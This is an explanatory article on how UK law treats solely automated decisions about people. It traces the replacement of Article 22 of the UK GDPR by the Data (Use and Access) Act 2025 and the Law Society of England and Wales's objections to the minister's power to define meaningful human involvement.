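# The Law Society of England and Wales on automated decision-making in UK data protection reform

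## How UK law treats decisions made by machine, and what the reform changed

The Law Society of England and Wales is the professional body that represents solicitors there; a separate body regulates their conduct. It comments on bills because solicitors will have to advise on the resulting law, both to organisations that must comply and to people who want to challenge a decision. In a report on the government's first proposals for data protection reform, the Law Gazette recalled that the Society had investigated the use of algorithms in criminal justice in 2019, before the reform began, and that bias in AI software had emerged as a major theme. The Law Society of Scotland is a separate organisation and takes its own positions on the same bills.

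The reform concerns when an organisation may let software alone make important decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, offer a job interview or pay a benefit. Until February 2026, the rules were in Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that the UK kept from the EU after Brexit.

### The original Article 22

The UK GDPR still carries its EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

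The article did not specify how much human involvement took a decision outside its scope, so organisations looked to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The test in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* was whether a person reviewed the result before applying it and had discretion to alter it, and a token gesture did not count. On that reading, a factory that calculates each shift's pay from automatically monitored productivity is taking solely automated decisions, but a manager who reads clocking-in data and then decides to warn a late employee is not. The ICO gave entitlement to housing benefit as an example of a legal effect, and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. Recommendations for television programmes would usually have neither kind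 of effect.

Article 22 allowed solely automated significant decisions in three situations:

- the decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- domestic law required or authorised it;
- the person had given explicit consent.

An organisation that relied on contract or consent had to provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relied on legal authority instead, section 14 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) required it to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that the decision was solely automated. The person then had one month to ask the organisation to reconsider the decision or to make a new one that was not solely automated.

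Special category data, which is sensitive information such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions, had extra protection. Even when one of the three exceptions applied, an organisation could base the decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

### From consultation to Act

On 16 June 2021, the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform recommended abolishing Article 22. Boris Johnson had asked the group, led by the former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith, for ideas on regulation after Brexit. According to Computer Weekly, the taskforce argued that the article hampered the British AI industry. The government then consulted on the idea in "Data: a new direction", which ran from 10 September to 19 November 2021 and drew 2,924 responses.

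The government published its reply, *Data* (2022), on 17 June 2022, according to a Commons statement by the minister responsible, Julia Lopez (2022). In it, ministers reported that the vast majority of those who answered the question opposed removing Article 22, and that respondents regarded human review of an automated decision as a key safeguard. Respondents also described confusion over the word "solely" and over how much human involvement would take a decision outside that term. Ministers dropped the plan to remove Article 22 and proposed to recast it as a right to specific safeguards instead of a general prohibition. Every bill that followed included that idea.

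EU adequacy is the European Commission's finding that UK law protects personal data well enough for the data to flow freely from the EU to the UK. The government argued in 2022 that a country can be adequate without having the same rules as the EU, and that its reforms were therefore compatible with keeping adequacy.

The legislation took four years from consultation to statute, and the clause on automated decisions changed its number on the way.

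| Version | Introduced | Provision on automated decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) | Commons, 18 July 2022 | Clause 11 | Withdrawn on 8 March 2023 |
| DPDI (No. 2) Bill | Commons, 8 March 2023 | Clause 11 | Carried over to a new session in November 2023, without "No. 2" in its name |
| DPDI Bill, Lords version | Lords, 6 December 2023 | Clause 14 | Fell in May 2024 |
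| Data (Use and Access) Bill (DUA Bill) | Lords, 23 October 2024 | Clause 80 | Royal Assent on 19 June 2025; now section 80 of the Act |

The first DPDI Bill never had its second reading, the first full debate on a bill. The government cancelled the debate on the day it was due, 5 September 2022, after Liz Truss won the Conservative leadership (Woodhouse, 2023, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*). Much of the No. 2 Bill repeated the first, and its clause 11 already contained the scheme that is now law, in Articles 22A to 22D. Labour tried to amend the data protection provisions in committee in May 2023 and lost every vote. In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones wanted to add new clauses after clause 14 on automated decisions in the public sector. Two legal charities, JUSTICE and Public Law Project (2024), backed these clauses.

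The DPDI Bill had not passed when Rishi Sunak called an election for 4 July 2024, and it missed the 24 May deadline for completing outstanding legislation. The trade association techUK, in *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill falls* (2024), attributed this to a disagreement in the Lords over late amendments from the Department for Work and Pensions on data sharing, and Article 22 does not seem to have been the obstacle.

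The new Labour government took up most of the project within four months. Lawyers at Clifford Chance found in *UK data reform resurrected* (2024) that the DUA Bill closely resembled its predecessor in many respects. Ministers kept the replacement of Article 22. In *The Data (Use and Access) Bill is introduced*, Wilkins (2025) lists parts they left out, including a plan to replace data protection officers with "Senior Responsible Individuals".

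### Articles 22A to 22D

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) (the DUA Act) substitutes four articles for the old one.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. This puts into statute a test close to the ICO's earlier reading, but the Act does not define "meaningful". The one factor it names, which anyone judging the matter must consider among others, is how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. The more a profile has settled the outcome, the harder it seems to be to call the human involvement meaningful, although the Act attaches no particular weight to this factor. A significant decision is still one with a legal or similarly significant effect,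 whether good or bad.

Article 22B contains what remains of the prohibition. An organisation may not take a solely automated significant decision based even partly on special category data unless the decision meets one of two conditions. Either it is based entirely on personal data whose use the person has explicitly consented to, or it is both necessary for a contract (or required or authorised by law) and justified by substantial public interest. In the Explanatory Notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), the government describes this as retaining the old conditions for special category data while removing them for everything else. That is right in substance, though the consent condition looks slightly tighter than before, because consent must now cover all the personal data behind the decision and not only the special category data.

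The same article bars organisations from basing a solely automated significant decision on a "recognised legitimate interest", whatever data the decision uses. Any use of personal data needs a lawful ground, and the Act creates this new one for a list of purposes such as crime prevention. An organisation relying on it does not have to weigh its own interest against the rights of the person concerned. For solely automated significant decisions, organisations can still use the older ground of legitimate interests, which does require that weighing.

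Article 22C sets out the safeguards for every solely automated significant decision about a person that uses personal data. The organisation must have measures in place to give the person information about such decisions and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old Article 22 already included the last three. The duty to inform is new to the Article, although section 14 of the 2018 Act already required written notice where the law authorised the decision. Article 22C does not require the information to be in writing and sets no one-month period. The government says in the Explanatory Notes that organisations may use personalised notifications or general notices, provided that the information is clear, easily accessible and helps people exercise their rights. The ICO has since issued draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026).

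Article 22D gives the Secretary of State delegated powers, meaning powers to change the law by regulations instead of a new Act. The minister may specify:

- cases in which there is, or is not, to be taken to be meaningful human involvement;
- kinds of decision that do, or do not, have a similarly significant effect;
- further requirements for the safeguards, including measures that will not be good enough to satisfy them.

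All such regulations go through the affirmative procedure, so they need approval from both Houses of Parliament, which can reject the text but cannot normally amend it.

The minister can use the power over safeguards only to add to the four measures, supplement them or rule out inadequate versions, and cannot use it to amend Article 22C. Under the powers over the two definitions, a minister could either widen or narrow the class of decisions that count as solely automated and significant. A decision that drops out of the class loses the protection of both Article 22B and Article 22C. Ministers had a similar power before, under section 14 of the 2018 Act, but it covered only further safeguards for decisions authorised by law. The Law Society's greatest concern about the reform was the power to settle what counts as meaningful human involvement.

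Section 80 also rewrites the parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies. Under them, a decision is significant only if its effects are adverse, and a body may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security or the prevention of crime, so long as it promptly reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement. The threshold for human involvement is lower still for the intelligence services. A decision does not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody takes that opportunity.

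### A refused loan under each rule

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The lender's software uses her income and payment history to predict that she will struggle to repay, and refuses her within seconds. No employee sees the application. This example is close to one the ICO gives. The refusal is a solely automated and significant decision under both the old law and the new.

Under the original Article 22, the decision had to fall under one of the three exceptions. Unless a law required or authorised the automated decision, the lender had to rely on contract or consent. It could have argued that the automated decision was necessary for entering into a loan agreement, but it would have had to defend the word "necessary", because an employee could have assessed the same two facts more slowly. Or it could have asked for her explicit consent on the application form. In either case, it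 also had to let her obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the refusal.

The new articles apply to decisions from 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A lender refusing the same application now needs no exception. Income and payment history are not special category data, so the conditions in Article 22B do not apply. The lender still needs a lawful ground for using her data, and ordinary legitimate interests may be enough. It must also provide the four safeguards in Article 22C.

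So after a refusal, the applicant can do much the same as she could before the reform. But the lender no longer has to justify in advance leaving the decision to software. What she learns afterwards therefore matters more, because she can hardly contest a refusal she does not understand. Sargeant (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, points out that UK consumers are generally not entitled to reasons for a rejected credit application, and that a person may receive general information where a more personal explanation is needed.

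If the software had also drawn on the applicant's medical records, Article 22B would apply. The lender would then need either her explicit consent for all the personal data it used or a substantial public interest, which an ordinary loan is unlikely to involve. If an employee had clicked "confirm" on each refusal with no discretion to change it, the decision would still have counted as solely automated under the ICO's older guidance, and probably would under Article 22A. But regulations under Article 22D could provide that a check of that kind amounts to meaningful human involvement. The applicant would then have none of the four safeguards, even though the lender had reached its decision in the same way.

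## What the Law Society argued

The Law Society objected to this power in November 2024, when the DUA Bill reached the House of Lords. Its commission on algorithms in criminal justice had already examined software that helps decide where to send police, whom to release on parole and which visa applications to scrutinise. Legal Futures' *Panel urges regulation of algorithms used in criminal justice system* reports that the commission interviewed more than 75 experts and recommended strengthening data protection law to cover algorithms. Two years after that work, the government proposed loosening the law.

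### The 2021 consultation

In autumn 2021, ministers asked the public whether to abolish Article 22. The law firm B P Collins summarised the Society's response, alongside the ICO's, in early 2022. According to the firm, the Society said that AI was developing fast and that transparency, the oversight of algorithms and the rules for AI in the justice system needed more thought. It also wanted people to keep protections when a decision is solely automated.

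This does not amount to defending Article 22 as it stood, because people could have kept protections under a replacement, which is roughly what ministers later proposed. The firm does not report that the Society took a view on abolishing the article. It reports that the ICO made a more specific demand, to keep the right to human review. The statement that Article 22's safeguards should not be "watered down" comes from the Law Society of Scotland's separate response.

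The consultation also proposed requiring public authorities to report their use of algorithms in decision-making. According to B P Collins, the Society and the ICO both welcomed this as a way to build trust. Residents could learn from such reporting that their council uses software to assess benefit claims, but not necessarily why their own claim had failed.

Some of the Society's other answers relate less directly to automated decisions. Ministers wanted an exhaustive list of purposes exempt from the usual weighing of interests. This was the forerunner of the "recognised legitimate interest". The Society feared that such a list might not protect people adequately, and suggested a limited one that would change over time. So it does not seem to have opposed adaptable rules in principle.

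The Society also defended data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation works out the risks of using personal data before it starts. According to B P Collins, the Society thought these assessments helped businesses manage risk and were an essential tool for enforcement by the ICO. It opposed plans to cut record-keeping duties and to change subject access requests, which people use to obtain the data an organisation holds about them. Ministers were considering a fee for these requests and a new threshold for refusing them, which the Society thought could affect access to justice. If software refuses someone a loan, a subject access request may be the most practical way for them to check whether the lender had the right income figure.

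There is little record of the Law Society's position on the DPDI Bill that followed. Its *AI and lawtech policy*, a list of its policy work from June 2023 to February 2025, includes no briefing on the Bill.

### The response to the AI white paper

The government's March 2023 white paper on regulating AI proposed five principles, including transparency, fairness and "contestability and redress", which existing regulators would apply in their own fields. Ministers did not intend to put the framework into statute.

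According to the law firm Collyer Bristow, the Society published its response to the government's AI White Paper on 27 June 2023, while the DPDI (No. 2) Bill was before Parliament. The response concerned AI regulation, not Article 22 itself. Whittaker notes in *The Law Society response to UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* that it focused on justice and legal services, although parts might apply to other sectors by analogy.

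The Society liked the idea of letting each regulator adapt the rules to its field, but it wanted "firm legislation" as well as principles. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the Society's summary of its response, recommended that legislation clearly define "high-risk contexts", "dangerous capabilities" and "meaningful human intervention".

The last of these terms resembles two in data protection law. One is the human intervention that a person can request after a solely automated decision, and the other is the meaningful human involvement that prevents a decision from counting as solely automated. The Society's summary does not link its term to either, and a legal definition could have clarified both. A lender would then know how much an employee must do for a refusal to fall outside the rules on automated decisions, and a refused applicant would know what to expect when she asked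 for a person to review the decision.

The Society's own reason was that existing ways to challenge harm from AI were inadequate, mainly because the law did not clearly define terms such as this one, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain urged not to diverge from EU on AI*. That seems right as far as it goes. An applicant who suspects that an employee merely glanced at her file will struggle to make her case if it is unclear how much more than a glance the law requires.

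The Society's publications are less clear about who should write the definition. In its summary, the Society assigned the task to legislation, while in its press release, *Legal sector must play an integral role*, it called on the government to set out a definition. It did not ask in either document for a definition that only Parliament could change.

For human oversight to be effective, the Society argued, Whittaker reports, that the person overseeing an AI system should have the skills, resources and knowledge of the field to scrutinise it, and the authority to question or override its output. The ICO's older test for human involvement also depended on whether the reviewer could change the result. Requiring knowledge of the field goes further, because a loan officer may have the authority to overrule a credit score without knowing what would make it wrong. However, the Society was describing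 oversight of AI in general, and Whittaker does not present these requirements as the Society's proposed definition of meaningful human intervention.

The Society wanted mandatory disclosure of AI use in government and public services. Whittaker says the aim is for every citizen and consumer to know when and how AI systems make or inform decisions that affect them. Including decisions that AI only informs would extend the duty well beyond Article 22. If a council officer decides a housing benefit claim after considering a risk score, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 gave the claimant no rights. Under the Society's proposal, the council would still have to disclose the score's part in the decision. A private lender would apparently have no such duty, despite the reference to consumers, because the proposal was about government and public services.

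The Society also wanted the law to require an alternative review by a human where a decision could do substantial harm. Article 22 made human intervention depend on whether the decision was solely automated and whether its effect was significant. The Society's proposal depends on the harm, so it might cover some decisions in which an official had already taken part. It might also miss some solely automated decisions, if "substantial" harm is a higher bar than a "similarly significant" effect.

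Third, the Society called for "regulator-guided appeal mechanisms" to make those who use AI more accountable. Under Article 22, the organisation that made a decision also handled any challenge to it. Guidance from a regulator would bring in an outside standard. The financial regulator, for instance, might set rules for how lenders handle appeals against automated refusals. But the Society did not specify in its summary whether regulators would hear appeals themselves or only write rules for them, and the two systems would differ greatly in what they cost and how people used them.

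The Society also recommended that systems be interpretable, so that when one makes a wrong prediction, people can understand why the decision was wrong and find the error in the mechanism that produced it. This would matter in an appeal, since correcting one applicant's refusal does little for the next applicant if the fault stays in the software.

The Society also wanted the law to specify where the use of AI is unacceptable and where AI should not make "zero-sum decisions". Whittaker's signs of high risk include systems that take effect immediately without human review, uses that are regulated activities, and significant influence on human rights. An instant refusal of a consumer loan seems to show at least the first two. The DPDI (No. 2) Bill would have let lenders make most such refusals without relying on one of Article 22's exceptions. The Society does not mention that bill in its summary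 or press release.

Over the next year and a half, the Law Society contributed to several other consultations and inquiries on technology, covering the scraping of web data to train AI, court interpreting, industrial strategy, copyright, and a government tool for managing AI. The Society lists no demand about automated decisions under data protection law in its own accounts of them.

### The objection to the minister's power

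The Lords held the second reading of the DUA Bill on 19 November 2024. In its *Westminster update* for that week, the Law Society said it had argued that the power to change the definition of meaningful human involvement by regulations could expand the use of automated decisions, affect legal certainty and weaken the human role.

The Society did not spell out the steps there, but they are easy to infer. The bill gave a minister control over what counts as meaningful human involvement. Because the safeguards do not apply to decisions that have such involvement, the minister would largely control who gets them.

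If a minister used the power to declare that a brief check is meaningful, the law would require less human work, which is the dilution the Society feared. Automation would probably increase, because an organisation that could avoid the safeguards with a brief check would have less reason to pay for a thorough one. But the number of decisions that the law calls solely automated could fall, since many of them would now count as human decisions.

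Suppose the lender that refused the loan employs ten people to review the applications its software has marked for refusal. Each spends a quarter of an hour on a file and sometimes overturns the result, so the refusals are not solely automated. New regulations then provide that a decision is not solely automated if an employee sees the software's recommendation and can override it. The lender keeps one employee, who spends ten seconds on each file. The applicant now gets neither a real assessment by a person nor the four safeguards of Article 22C. Before the regulations, she would have had the assessment or, if the lender had already cut its staff in this way, probably the safeguards.

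Legal certainty suffers because ministers can change the rules by regulation, without a new Act. A solicitor advising the applicant would have to check which regulations were in force on the day of the refusal. If the lender dismissed nine reviewers because one minister's regulations allowed it, it might have to replace them when another minister set a stricter standard.

This part of the argument is more open to dispute than the rest, because regulations can also make the law clearer. The bill did not define "meaningful". A regulation stating that a ten-second check does not count would be clearer to lenders and applicants than the bill was, and would extend the safeguards to more people. The Society had asked for a definition seventeen months earlier. Its two positions are compatible if it wanted a definition that would not change, but the power it criticised could also have been used to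 supply the detail it had found missing.

The Society also did not say in the update what it wanted done about the power. Parliament could have removed it, written a fuller definition into the bill, or allowed ministers to raise the standard for human involvement but not lower it. The last option would have addressed the fear that the standard would be diluted, but the law could still have changed. A fuller definition would have been more certain, but Parliament might have had to pass another Act if new ways of working made it obsolete.

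Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister in charge of the bill, told peers that human involvement had to be meaningful "or else it does not count", according to Hansard's *Second Reading*, the official record of the debate. She presented this as a remedy for token human involvement under the old law. It does not fully answer the Society's concern about what a later minister could declare to be meaningful. However, the Society wrote only that the power "potentially" allowed wider automation, and did not claim that any minister planned to use it that way.

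### What peers made of it

The Society told its members that peers had raised its concerns "a number of times" in the debate, and gave two examples. Lord Bassam of Brighton, a Labour peer, spoke about EU adequacy. In the passage the Society quotes, he said the Society "remains concerned about the UK's ability" to meet the EU's standards and that, in its view, Clause 84 "deregulates the transfer of data across borders". He asked the minister for reassurance that this would not endanger the UK in the EU's 2025 assessment.

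Clause 84 dealt with sending personal data abroad, whereas the provisions on automated decisions were in Clause 80. Transfers matter for adequacy because data that arrives freely from the EU could be sent on from the UK to a country with weaker protection. The question was urgent because, as Lord Vaux of Harrowden reminded the House according to Hansard, the existing adequacy ruling would expire in June 2025. In the passage the Society quotes, Lord Bassam does not connect adequacy with human review, so the quotation is not evidence that the Society thought the UK would lose its adequacy status because of the new rules on automated decisions. In its summary of the responses to the 2021 proposals on data transfers, B P Collins reported a warning about adequacy from the ICO but none from the Society.

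The Society's second example was Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer. By its account, she mentioned the Society "directly when raising concerns around meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making". The link in Hansard is looser. To save time, Baroness Kidron listed five matters that troubled her:

- the secondary use of data;
- recognised legitimate interests;
- the weakening of purpose limitation, the rule that restricts organisations from reusing data for a new purpose;
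- protections in automated decision-making;
- a ministerial power to add to the list of special category data.

She then said that these concerns were "shared variously" by seven organisations she named, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, "The Law Society" and Big Brother Watch, and by others. She did not say which organisation held which concern, or which of the UK's law societies she meant. In that passage, she did not mention meaningful human involvement or the minister's power to redefine it.

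So the Society described the speech as more specific than it was. Its argument does not depend on that description, since it made the argument in its own name. But the speech is poor evidence that Baroness Kidron had adopted the particular objection to the minister's power.

### After Royal Assent

The bill became law on 19 June 2025 with the power still in it. The next day the Law Society (2025) welcomed the Act's "impetus to modernise data use" and the easier sharing of information for public services such as the NHS. It remained concerned about data protection, legal safeguards and adequacy. It also wanted more clarity on how AI companies may use copyrighted material without permission.

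Ian Jeffery, the Society's chief executive, said the government needed to ensure the UK kept its adequacy decision, which he considered crucial to the confidence of businesses, lawyers and clients. He said the debate on AI regulation was still to come.

The press statement does not mention automated decisions, human review or the minister's power to redefine meaningful human involvement. "Legal safeguards" might be meant to include them, but Jeffery spoke of safeguards only for the use of "personal data and publicly available content". The omission is weak evidence that the Law Society changed its mind, because the statement is so short. The statement also does not show that the Society renewed its objection to Article 22D.

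### Which calls concerned the bills

The Society's objection to the minister's power is its only recorded position on automated decisions that addressed a clause in one of the data protection bills. Its 2021 answers addressed proposals for data protection reform, before there was a bill. In its response on AI policy, it called for mandatory transparency, compulsory human review, regulator-guided appeals and a definition of meaningful human intervention. Ministers could have accepted or rejected all of these without changing Article 22.

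| Subject | Data protection consultation, 2021 | AI white paper, 2023 | DUA Bill, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Welcomed compulsory reporting of algorithms by public authorities | Mandatory disclosure of AI in government and public services | No specific call on record |
| Human review | Keep protections for people subject to solely automated decisions | Define "meaningful human intervention"; require human review where harm is substantial | Objected to the minister's power to redefine meaningful human involvement |
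| Redress | Opposed changes to subject access requests | Regulator-guided appeals | No specific call on record |

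## The case for the reform and the case for stricter limits

### Why ministers and industry wanted change

Ministers argued that Article 22 protected people less well than its wording suggested. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, a copy of the official record, Baroness Jones told peers in November 2024 that the rules were unclear, and that organisations were unsure when they could leave a decision to software or which safeguards then applied. She said some resorted to "hollow attempts at token human involvement", and that the bill set out the safeguards much more clearly.

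The point about token involvement is the strongest part of the case for the reform. Under the old article, a lender unsure whether an exception covered it had a reason to pay an employee to click "confirm" on each refusal. If nobody challenged this, the lender could treat the refusals as human decisions and offer no safeguards. Under the new articles, it can tell the applicant that software refused the loan and let her ask for a person to intervene. She may be better off, as long as the law still covers lenders that continue to present automated refusals as human decisions.

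The trade association techUK also argued, in its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), that most automated decisions are low-risk, such as those that personalise a service, speed up a login or make a first check on eligibility for credit. The bill would ease restrictions on these and keep strict safeguards for decisions such as mortgage reviews and hiring. techUK expected quicker services and more consistent application of rules. It cited a US Department of Veterans Affairs system that cut the time taken to process paper letters by 90%, and an estimate by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that its models for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

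Most of these examples did not need the reform. Article 22 never restricted faster logins, because a login is not a significant decision. The DWP cites human involvement as a key safeguard in its fraud detection, according to Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*. The savings therefore do not seem to depend on removing people. techUK's argument works better for routine credit decisions. These matter to the applicant, but software can make them from a few facts. techUK also accepted that AI can amplify inequality and that a right to human review is essential for significant decisions.

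techUK quoted the ICO's view that the new approach "strikes a good balance" between the benefits of automation and extra protection for special category data. The ICO's support carries weight because it would have to enforce the rules. In 2021, however, it had recommended extending Article 22 to partly automated decisions, according to delli Santi (2025), in *Briefing*, written for the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group. The ICO may have changed its mind, or it may have judged only the bill in front of it.

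### What the critics proposed

Public Law Project wanted the restriction in Article 22B to cover every significant decision, whatever data it used. JUSTICE, in *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), and the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, in *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill for Committee Stage* (2025), said MPs should reject the whole of clause 80. Delli Santi agreed, and also wanted Parliament to extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions, such as a council officer's decision on a benefit claim made with the help of a risk score.

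The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on data and AI, instead drafted nine amendments to the clause in its *Policy briefing* (2025). They would have required organisations to tell people about automation before and after a decision, explain the result to them personally and answer a challenge within a month. Organisations would also have had to document the safeguards before taking any such decision. None of the amendments would have restored the general prohibition, although the institute regretted its loss. Big Brother Watch lists the institute among the groups that had supported removing clause 80 in the Lords, so the amendments look like a fallback for a bill that was likely to pass.

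### Restriction by default or safeguards on request

JUSTICE objected that the reform moves the burden from the organisation to the individual. People who have to complain before anything happens may not know that they can, or may lack the confidence to do it. The bill also did not require organisations to inform people or hear from them before the decision, so they could be harmed before they had a chance to respond. The Ada Lovelace Institute added that organisations treat a prohibition very differently from a permission with safeguards attached. For example, a lender that needs an exception has to consult its lawyers before it switches the software on, while a lender that needs only a complaints process can switch it on and wait for complaints.

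At a ministerial roundtable that Open Rights Group attended, the government replied that people could still opt out by using the separate right to object in Article 21 of the UK GDPR. Delli Santi answered that an organisation can override an objection because of its own interests, whereas the right in Article 22 was unconditional. Organisations can indeed override objections, although Article 21 requires them to demonstrate compelling grounds. Calling the Article 22 right unconditional overstates the old law, which had three exceptions.

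Ministers also relied on the new wording about meaningful human involvement, which makes it harder to pass off a rubber-stamped decision as a human one. Public Law Project pointed out that this does not answer the complaint, because the restriction no longer applies to decisions that use no special category data. People subject to those decisions get only the safeguards.

The government's impact assessment accepted that automated decisions can discriminate, but cited the bill's continued restriction on special category data as mitigation. Big Brother Watch replied that ordinary data can stand in for sensitive data, since a postcode may indicate race and an occupation may indicate sex. JUSTICE cited an Amazon recruitment tool that did not collect applicants' sex but still discriminated against women based on other details. According to Public Law Project, an algorithm marked down the A-level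 results of disadvantaged students in England in 2020 without using sensitive data.

These cases are good evidence that the type of data is a poor guide to the harm. They are weaker evidence for keeping the old Article 22, which was already in force when the A-level algorithm caused harm. Some of the critics' other examples were never solely automated. JUSTICE cited COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending for American courts, but a judge passes the sentence. Such examples support delli Santi's proposal to cover partly automated decisions more than they support keeping Article 22 unchanged.

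Cases from the EU, where the original article still applies, are more relevant. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited the Italian data protection authority's finding that Deliveroo had acted unlawfully in using a platform to manage more than 8,000 riders through automated decisions. It also cited a Dutch ruling against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

In the Lords, critics tried to extend the safeguards to "predominantly" automated decisions. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 16th Dec 2024* (2024), Baroness Jones replied that such decisions already include meaningful human involvement and so do not need the safeguards. This is true only if somebody checks that the involvement is meaningful. Baroness Kidron feared that organisations would add trivial human involvement to avoid their duties. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again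 with an amendment at report stage on 21 January 2025. The science minister, Lord Vallance, said that the change would create uncertainty and might deter useful automation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (1st Day) (Continued)* (2025). Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, also preferred a clear line between decisions with and without meaningful human involvement. Lord Clement-Jones did not move the amendment.

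Baroness Jones gave a similar answer to a proposed ban on automated decisions that breach the Equality Act, saying that organisations already had to obey the Act. She had tabled the same amendment while in opposition.

Viscount Camrose wanted an amendment requiring AI systems used in automated decisions to have due regard to the five principles of the 2023 white paper. Lord Vallance objected that separate principles for AI would confuse a law that applies to all technologies alike. Peers rejected the amendment by 112 votes to 79, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

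The Law Society took no recorded position on the default rule, "predominantly" automated decisions or the Camrose amendment. In 2021 it wanted people to keep protections, and both sides said they were providing some. Its 2023 call for compulsory human review of decisions that could do substantial harm is closer to the critics' position, but that call was about AI regulation in general.

### Who should define meaningful human involvement

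The Law Society objected to the minister's power, as did all four campaign groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute and several peers. They disagreed about what should replace it.

Public Law Project wanted Parliament to set a minimum standard for reviewers, who would need competence, training, authority to alter the decision and an analytical understanding of the data. Ministers could have added detail to this standard but could not have used regulations to lower it. Baroness Jones had proposed the same test for the DPDI Bill while in opposition. She was the minister when Lord Clement-Jones put it to her in committee, where several of her old amendments were up for debate. She replied that the bill already ruled out box-ticking and that ICO guidance required active involvement, according to Parallel Parliament.

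Of all the proposals, this test comes closest to the Law Society's 2023 request that people who oversee AI have the skills, knowledge and authority to question it. There is no record that the Law Society backed the amendment.

Big Brother Watch objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that Parliament should make the law and courts should interpret it. It said a power to declare that involvement "is, or is not" meaningful would let a politician interpret the law instead. The need for approval by both Houses did not reassure the group, which noted that MPs had last refused to approve regulations of this kind in 1978.

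According to Parallel Parliament, Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, told the committee that Uber had used software to accuse drivers of fraud and dismiss them, with some human involvement. He said a Dutch court had found this involvement to be little more than "a purely symbolic act", so Article 22 applied. A British minister could declare the same kind of check sufficient, and drivers in Britain would then lose a protection that drivers in the Netherlands have. The case illustrates the Law Society's fear about a weakened human role.

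Baroness Jones defended the power as a way to update protections quickly as technology changes. A minister would have to consult the Information Commissioner, act rationally and win the approval of both Houses. Lord Vallance added that meaningful involvement depends on context, so the government had not prescribed it in the bill. He suggested that regulations could, for example, set a deadline for organisations to provide human intervention, according to Parallel Parliament. That example does not help his case much, because a deadline would come under the power to add to the safeguards, while the critics' main worry was the power to decide who gets them.

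The ministers' argument about context is stronger. The review that a mortgage application needs would be excessive for a small overdraft, and a single test in an Act might suit neither. But guidance from the regulator is flexible too. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed deleting the minister's powers over both definitions and requiring the ICO to publish guidance within six months, because the ICO learns from its investigations and its contact with industry. Guidance does not settle the law, though, and it helps little if the regulator seldom acts. Delli Santi cited a freedom of information disclosure that the ICO had acted on one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024.

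In committee, Viscount Camrose tried to remove the powers, arguing that organisations, or courts if there was a dispute, should apply the terms with ministerial guidance. He did not press the amendments. In January, Lord Clement-Jones proposed that the minister and the ICO should jointly produce a definition within six months or explain why none was needed. Viscount Colville supported this but worried that the government might use the process to weaken the definition. Lord Vallance said the government supported the ICO's existing guidance on the term. Lord Clement-Jones did not move the amendment.

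Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove clause 80 in order to draw out the government's intentions. In response, Lord Vallance promised to require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and solely automated decisions, as an early priority once the bill became law, but he left its contents to the regulator. Lord Clement-Jones withdrew the amendment, though he still called the clause "probably the weakest link in the Bill", according to Parallel Parliament.

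In the Commons on 12 February 2025, Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, resumed the argument by saying that ministers could use regulations to set the safeguards aside. The minister, Chris Bryant, replied that the government had added meaningful human involvement, which "was not in the previous version of the Bill", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025). He was wrong, because the previous bill, the DPDI Bill, already contained the phrase and the power to define it. Collins later proposed a new clause to give Parliament more scrutiny of changes to the safeguards. JUSTICE supported the clause but expected it to bring only a slight improvement, and the Act does not include it.

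### Whether a human reviewer makes decisions fairer

The Ada Lovelace Institute cited a study by Sele and Chugunova in which putting a human in the loop made participants 7% more likely to support automated decisions but generally made the decisions less accurate. Both sides of the debate had mostly assumed that a competent reviewer improves a decision. If the finding holds for lending, a rule that requires human involvement could give applicants more confidence in a less accurate system.

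Public Law Project, which called human involvement "not a panacea", noted that reviewers may not understand the system, may lack the authority to overrule it, may have too little time or may defer to it out of habit. Sometimes nobody could understand how the software reached its result. Requiring reviewers to have competence and authority addresses the first two problems, but it does not give them enough time to review each file.

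There is still a case for human review despite the finding on accuracy. A reviewer who changes many sound decisions may lower average accuracy and still be the only person who can correct a particular mistake, such as an income figure that belongs to someone else. That favours review on request, where the applicant can point to the error, over a routine human check of every file. The government chose review on request, but it works only if the applicant knows enough to ask.

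### Whether people learn enough to contest a decision

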